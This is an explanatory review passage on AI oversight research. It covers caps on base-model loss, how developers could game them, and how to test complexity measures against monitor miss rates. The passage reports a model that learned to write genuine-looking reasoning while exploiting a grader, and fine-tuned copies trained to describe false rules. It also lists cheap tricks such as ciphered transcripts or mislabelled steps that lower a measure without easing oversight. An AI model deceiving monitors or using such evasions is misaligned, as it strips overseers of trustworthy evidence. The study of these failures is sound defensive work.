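These examples prove that capability can rise while loss stays still, but they don't show how much of recent progress happened that way. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for models with public weights. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured the loss of each one's base model on text from after the training data ended, adjusting for the tokeniser. He then fitted a formula of the form

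capability index = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

Among models with the same loss, the score rose by an estimated 6.9 points per year (the coefficient *c*), with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, and 6.9 points is 52% of that, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other material.

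If the figure carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could cut the rate of progress by at most about half. Ivanov is far from certain that it does. In particular, companies that couldn't improve their base models would put more effort into everything else, so progress at a fixed loss might speed up. The estimate is also somewhat fragile because newer models tend to have lower losses, which makes it hard to separate the effects of loss and date with only 19 models. Still, loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in the scores, so loss is useful as a measure of capability.

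Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for further training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap. This is a more serious problem than a slowdown of only half. They still support the proposal because an incomplete standard would provide some time and companies could add other limits later.

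### Gaming a limit on loss

Developers normally want their loss to be low. Under a cap they would want it to look high, and it is easy to make a good model predict badly. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model assigns zero probability to the first Z in the test text, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

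An auditor would notice that. A subtler method is to take 7% of each real token's probability and give it to tokens that never occur in real text. This adds ln(1/0.93), or 0.073, to the loss, enough to move a model from 0.68 to 0.75. The model would still rank the real tokens in the same order, and a developer could quickly undo the change. Small changes in how a company formats the test or arranges its training can also shift the loss, which was one of Kaplan's objections, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary.

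Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company has hidden. They admit that some cases would be unclear. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and either choice could change the model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction. Davidmanheim thinks a base model's loss is nonetheless harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Benchmark scores, for example, can instead overstate a model's capability, and Epoch AI warns that developers can cause this in its index by optimising for particular benchmarks.

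A company could also defeat the cap's purpose while complying with it honestly. Kaplan expects a cap to push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. A cap on finished models would also leave companies free to keep discovering better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call these unused methods an overhang, and worry that they could leak to competitors or allow very rapid progress once the cap ends. They would therefore also like to limit research on pretraining methods.

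Kaplan proposes replacing the single cap with several measurements. He would track capability after all training is complete, test directly whether models can evade monitors, and measure how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measurements would cover much of what loss misses. However, tracking capability after training has the same problems as benchmarks, and the acceleration of research is hard to measure precisely, as the wide range in METR's estimates for Anthropic suggests. Kaplan calls the evidence for his position preliminary and circumstantial.

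### What loss tells an overseer

A lower loss probably does make one form of oversight harder. A base model predicts each token of the test text in a single forward pass, without writing out any working first, and OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity. The loss therefore roughly measures what a model can do without a chain of thought, averaged over many mostly easy predictions. This fits OpenAI's earlier finding that base models with lower losses reason better without writing anything down. A limit on NLS depth would not prevent this improvement in unwritten reasoning.

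Prediction loss can miss differences that matter for oversight. GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but o1 is more capable. o1 also normally writes a long chain of thought before it answers, while GPT-4o doesn't, so a monitor that can read this text has much more evidence about how o1 reached its answer.

Loss also describes only the model, but the chance of catching the model misbehaving depends on the monitor too. If a company builds its agent and its monitor from the same base model, lowering that model's loss should improve both. Which one improves more depends on the task, as in the Elo study described earlier.

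A cap on loss might not make models easier to oversee overall. It would slow the growth of unwritten reasoning, but the extra reinforcement learning that Kaplan expects could give models more control over what they write in their chains of thought. Nobody in this exchange has measured which effect is larger.

Pachocki's proposal partly avoids the problem, because it uses loss only to decide when developers should stop. When they may continue depends on how well they can understand and monitor models, which needs a separate measure. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that continuing is safe, or is likely to find out soon. Kaplan's tests of whether models can evade monitors would at least measure the right thing. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that progress in monitoring deserves as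 much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

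## Testing a candidate against what overseers catch

Tests of whether models can evade monitors, like those Kaplan proposes, would also show which complexity measures are worth computing. A measure that tracks oversight difficulty should be higher when monitors miss a model's misbehavior more often. But a correlation between the measure and the miss rate could easily mislead, because both tend to be higher for more capable models.

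### A procedure for testing a measure

A fair test has seven steps:

1. Choose models that differ in the measure but not in size. To test opaque serial depth, for example, a developer could train versions of one model that run the same layers once, twice or four times for each token.
2. Fix the tasks, the overseer, its budget and the rate of false alarms for every model.
3. Write down which results would count as failure.
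4. Run the tests and record the outcomes, such as the share of bad actions that the overseer misses.
5. Compare the models' ranking on the measure with their ranking on the outcome.
6. Control for capability.
7. Repeat the test on model families that nobody used to develop the measure, without adjusting its settings.

A common way to compare two rankings of models is Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs they put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if the rankings agree on 33 and disagree on 12, τ is 21/45, or 0.47. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

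Some pairs of models will be too close to rank. If a monitor misses 20% of bad runs, a miss rate measured on 200 bad runs will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. Two models with true miss rates of 20% and 22% could therefore come out in either order.

Writing down the failure conditions first matters because researchers could adjust the settings of most complexity measures until the result looked good. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) registered its hypotheses in advance, then tested whether the number of operations in a small model predicted how quickly and accurately people could work out the model's answers. A team testing an oversight measure might agree to reject it if its correlation with the miss rate, after controlling for capability, is below 0.3 in any of three model families.

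The threshold also affects how many models the team needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, the team needs about 30 models, and for a correlation of 0.3 it needs about 85. Few developers have 85 comparable large models, so most tests will have to use small models or fine-tuned copies of a single model.

### Controlling for capability

Suppose a team tests a measure and finds these correlations, which are invented for illustration:

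- Measure and oversight failure: 0.70
- Measure and capability: 0.90
- Capability and oversight failure: 0.75

The 0.70 looks impressive until we ask how much of it capability could account for. The partial correlation answers this by removing the part of each quantity that capability predicts, then correlating what is left:

partial correlation = (0.70 − 0.90 × 0.75) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.75²)) = 0.025 / 0.288 ≈ 0.09

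Someone who already knew the models' capability would therefore learn almost nothing more from the measure. With only 20 models, though, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.38 to 0.52, so the team couldn't rule out a moderately useful measure. At a correlation of 0.90, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in the measure, which leaves little to test, so the team would do better to look for models in which the two are less closely linked.

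Noisy capability scores cause the opposite error. Suppose the figures above came from a perfect measure of capability, and another team used one in which a fifth of the variation was random error. The two correlations with capability would fall to 0.80 and 0.67, and the partial correlation would rise to 0.36. The candidate would then pass a threshold of 0.3, even though the models had not changed.

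A low partial correlation also doesn't prove that complexity is harmless. Greater complexity might make a model more capable, which might make it harder to oversee, and controlling for capability would hide this effect. But a low partial correlation would still show that an overseer could use capability scores instead, which are often easier to get.

### Lessons from generalisation measures

Machine learning researchers have already tested complexity measures against another outcome, the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's results on training examples and on new ones. They proposed dozens of measures to predict this gap but tested most of them on only a few networks. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) then compared about 40 of them on the same networks.

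"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" varied seven training and design settings, such as learning rate, width and depth, and trained an image classifier for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations of three values per setting. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. Training stopped at the same loss for every network, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted the gap between training and test accuracy. An oversight test similarly needs to compare models that do the main task about equally well.

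Jiang and colleagues calculated an overall Kendall's τ across all the networks. They also calculated a controlled figure by comparing only networks that differed in a single setting, then averaging the results over the seven settings.

| Measure | Overall τ | Controlled τ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound (based on how much each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 | −0.43 |
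| Path norm (based on the weights along every path through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness (how easily small relative changes to the weights spoil the fit) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Imaginary measure that knows only the network's depth | 0.36 | 0.11 |

The last row shows why the controlled figure matters. A measure that only identified deep networks would score about as well overall as the path norm, but it would have no predictive value when any of the other six settings changed. Classical theory suggests that networks with a higher parameter count or spectral bound should generalise worse, but in these tests they tended to generalise better. A measure of oversight difficulty could fail in the same way, so testers need to check the direction of its correlation as well as the strength.

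Sharpness looked like a promising candidate in this study, but averages can hide serious failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 24 of the measures using 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one set of conditions. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the conditions on one dataset, pictures of house numbers, but none was reliable on both that dataset and a set of small photographs. The procedure above therefore rejects a measure that fails in any model family, even if its average is good.

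*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) proves that, for networks with far more parameters than training examples, no bound calculated only from the network and its training data can be accurate for every learning method and every source of data. The same network and training data are compatible with many different error rates on unseen examples, but the bound has the same value for all of them. A complexity measure calculated only from a model's weights has a similar problem, since its value is the same whether the overseer is a novice with an hour or an expert with a month.

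Agreement with common sense is a much weaker test than any of these. For example, *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supports its measure of task difficulty partly by showing that it ranks three image datasets in the expected order (handwritten digits, then small photographs, then large ones), but counting the pixels would give the same order.

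### Auditing networks with hidden rules

Fine-tuned copies of one model come closest to the design an oversight test needs. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it. Each rule is a decision tree that tests one to four of the facts.

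The auditor is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from ten of the copy's decisions, sometimes along with the output of an interpretability tool. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other cases, and the score is how often its answers match the copy's. The copies are all the same size, and the auditor and its budget are fixed, so the copies differ mainly in their rules.

For copies trained without explanations, an auditor with no tool was 94.4% accurate when the rule tested one fact, but only 57.2% when it tested four, not much better than guessing. The best tool raised these figures to 96.6% and 60.8%. Zhong and colleagues also trained some copies to explain their rules honestly and others to describe a false rule. An auditor that read these explanations averaged 81.8% accuracy on the honest copies and 73.1% on the others.

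*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) used 80 of the car-buying copies to study a different question, whether damage to a model's general abilities affects the results of audits. Researchers deliberately train "model organisms" to misbehave or hide something so that they can test auditing methods on them, and this training often causes such damage.

At first, auditing seemed to be more accurate on copies that did better on tests of general knowledge and conversation. Each of nine auditing methods was run five times on each copy, and all eight that used a language model showed this pattern, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 after controlling for the number of facts in the rule.

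But one of the eight methods used only the ten decisions. All ten followed the hidden rule whether or not the copy was good at conversation, so the copy's general ability couldn't have affected this method's success. Yet the correlation was just as strong, so something other than general ability had to be influencing both.

The number of facts in a decision tree is a poor measure of how complex its rule is. *Pando* filled in the final decisions at random, so both branches of a test sometimes led to the same answer. One rule with three facts came down to "buy the car if it is used", and all nine methods recovered it perfectly. Another depended on all three of its facts (brand, number of seats and price), and average accuracy on it was 63%.

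Wang and colleagues therefore measured each rule's effective complexity by how well the best possible rule with a single fact could imitate it.

| Facts in the rule | Average accuracy of the best single-fact rule | Rules that a single fact reproduces exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 82.8% | 10 of 20 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 0 of 20 |

This score correlated at 0.46 to 0.78 with the accuracy of the nine methods, and at about 0.35 with general ability. Once the researchers controlled for the score, none of the links between general ability and audit success remained statistically significant. Simple rules were easier to find, and training a copy to follow one did less damage to its other abilities.

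In the invented example, capability produced an apparent link between complexity and oversight failure, whereas here complexity produced one between capability and audit success. In either case, a tester who measured only complexity or only capability could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The result is the best evidence so far that, among models of the same size, a kind of complexity predicts how well auditors do. However, the score is calculated from the same cases the auditors had to predict, so some of the correlation is built in. Calculating it also requires knowing the copy's decisions and which ten facts might matter, and nobody has an equivalent list for a general-purpose model. Audit results were also noisy, with five runs of the same method on one copy producing accuracies from 47% to 87%.

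Wang and colleagues also retrained all 80 copies with a gentler method and compared each copy with its original, so that the rule stayed the same within each pair. For the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, changes in the copies' general ability and in the naturalness of their outputs explained 25% of the variation in how much accuracy changed. So damage to a model may affect some tools after all. No other tool showed an equally robust link.

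To test whether such patterns carry over to other tasks, Wang and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B one of three medical biases, based on a patient's race, gender or age, and had auditors examine 163 of them. For race, copies with better medical knowledge revealed more about the bias to one interpretability tool (a correlation of 0.49). For gender, copies that were better at conversation revealed less (−0.40). Auditors found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily; the copies mentioned race in 79% of their biased decisions but age in only 9%. Without tools, auditors used an average of only 3.4 of the 15 turns allowed, so testers should record how much effort an auditor actually uses as well as how much it is allowed.

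### The closest direct tests

No published study appears to have computed a formal complexity measure (such as description length, the LLC or opaque serial depth) for a range of similarly capable models and compared the results with what monitors or auditors caught. Redwood Research expects NLS depth to add significantly to other evidence about monitorability, but says more research is needed to find out how useful it is.

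A pair of Google models provides one data point. DiffusionGemma has nearly the same design and size as Gemma 4 26B A4B, but it is a text diffusion model that revises each block of text up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes along the draft and a vector for each position. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated upper bounds on the opaque serial depth of both:

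| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between revisions | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

When they adapted OpenAI's monitoring tests to the two models, the results were similar for both, which fits the lower figure but not the higher one. To find out which figure was right, they replaced each vector with a mixture of a few likely tokens. The model kept its benchmark scores whether they used eight tokens or only those with a probability above 3%. Most of the tokens above 3% were guesses at the final text or close to it.

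This is a reasonable argument for treating the revisions as readable, but Engels and colleagues needed the trained model to make it. Redwood's fixed rule can be applied without one, but it treats steps that feed in a weighted average of several tokens as unreadable. It would therefore probably give DiffusionGemma a high NLS depth, even though monitors did about as well on it as on Gemma 4. A comparison of two models isn't conclusive, and DiffusionGemma may not use its extra depth for hidden reasoning. Engels and colleagues warn that later models could use theirs that way, especially after heavy reinforcement learning.

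Another near miss concerns the chain of thought. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proved a limit on how much reading it can help a monitor that would otherwise see only the prompt:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the information, in nats, that the reasoning Z adds about the label Y (for example, whether the model cheated) beyond what the prompt X provides. If the reasoning adds 0.02 nats, even an ideal monitor can gain at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain much less, because it may misunderstand the reasoning or misjudge what counts as cheating.

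Calculating this quantity requires labels, so Anwar and colleagues instead used the information that the reasoning provides about the model's whole output. The reasoning can't help with monitoring unless it provides some of this information, but the information may have nothing to do with cheating. In their experiments, monitoring generally improved as this information increased. However, they compared versions of a model trained with different rewards, not a range of models matched for capability.

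The best precedent for testing the interpretability burden is a study of people. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people to use sets of written rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, and analysed results from the 367 who passed a practice test. Each new concept in the rules added about 6 seconds to people's answer times, and each extra line added about 1 second. Repeating terms made no significant difference.

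People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept separately and then referred to it by name than when the rules spelled it out each time. A compressor shortens text in much the same way, by storing a repeated phrase once and pointing back to it, so a shorter description can take longer to use. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the extra effort.

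### When a measure becomes a target

A measure can pass all these tests and still stop working once a regulator sets a limit on it. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who argued in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about the scores they use to judge whether a model organism is realistic.

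The invented correlations show how this could happen. The measure's correlation with oversight failure is 0.70, so it predicts failure fairly well as long as nobody is trying to change it. If a developer lowers the measure by one standard deviation and leaves capability unchanged, the three correlations imply that failures would fall by only about 0.13 standard deviations, even if the remaining link between the measure and failure is causal. Mistaking the 0.70 correlation for cause and effect would lead someone to expect a fall of 0.7 standard deviations.

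Developers would probably start with the cheapest changes, and for many measures these do little or nothing for the overseer:

| Measure | A way to lower it without making oversight easier | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Run the same layers repeatedly, or split the model into several | Count the operations behind each answer, across all the models involved |
| Description length | Store the weights less precisely | Compress every model with the same method, to the same loss |
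| LLC | Stop the sampler early | Rerun it until the loss levels off |
| Epiplexity of transcripts | Have the model write in a cipher | Check whether the transcripts have become harder to predict |
| Opaque serial depth | Label unreadable steps as readable | Reword the steps and see whether the model still does as well |
| Length of an explanation | Leave out parts of the network that matter only for rare inputs | Test the explanation on inputs that the developer didn't choose |

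If the rule for readable steps holds up, depth has an advantage over the other measures, because one honest way to lower it is to replace hidden reasoning with text, which gives a monitor more to read.

Scores from monitoring tests are closer to what overseers care about, but developers can game them too. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems with a grader that accepted any negative number as correct. They also rewarded the model when a monitor found no sign of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the grader, so its monitoring score would have improved while oversight got worse.

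Adding a reward for the information that the reasoning provides about the output reduced this behavior, so at least one formal measure has worked as a training target in small experiments. Optimizing heavily for this reward could lead a model to copy its answer into its reasoning, which would raise the score without explaining anything. Anwar and colleagues did not see this happen, but an auditor could check for it by measuring how much of the final answer appears word for word in the reasoning.

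The most general check is to repeat the oversight test whenever the measure improves. Suppose a developer reports a 75% fall in description length, and an auditor finds that a monitor now misses 19% of 400 bad runs instead of 20%. That difference could easily be chance, so the auditor has no reason to think the model is easier to oversee. The auditor should keep the monitor and the tasks secret, since a developer who had them could train the model to pass. Auditors can also look at many models together. If an unusual number of them score just below the limit, or if the measure no longer predicts the miss rate among models built since the limit took effect, developers have probably been lowering the measure without making their models easier to oversee.
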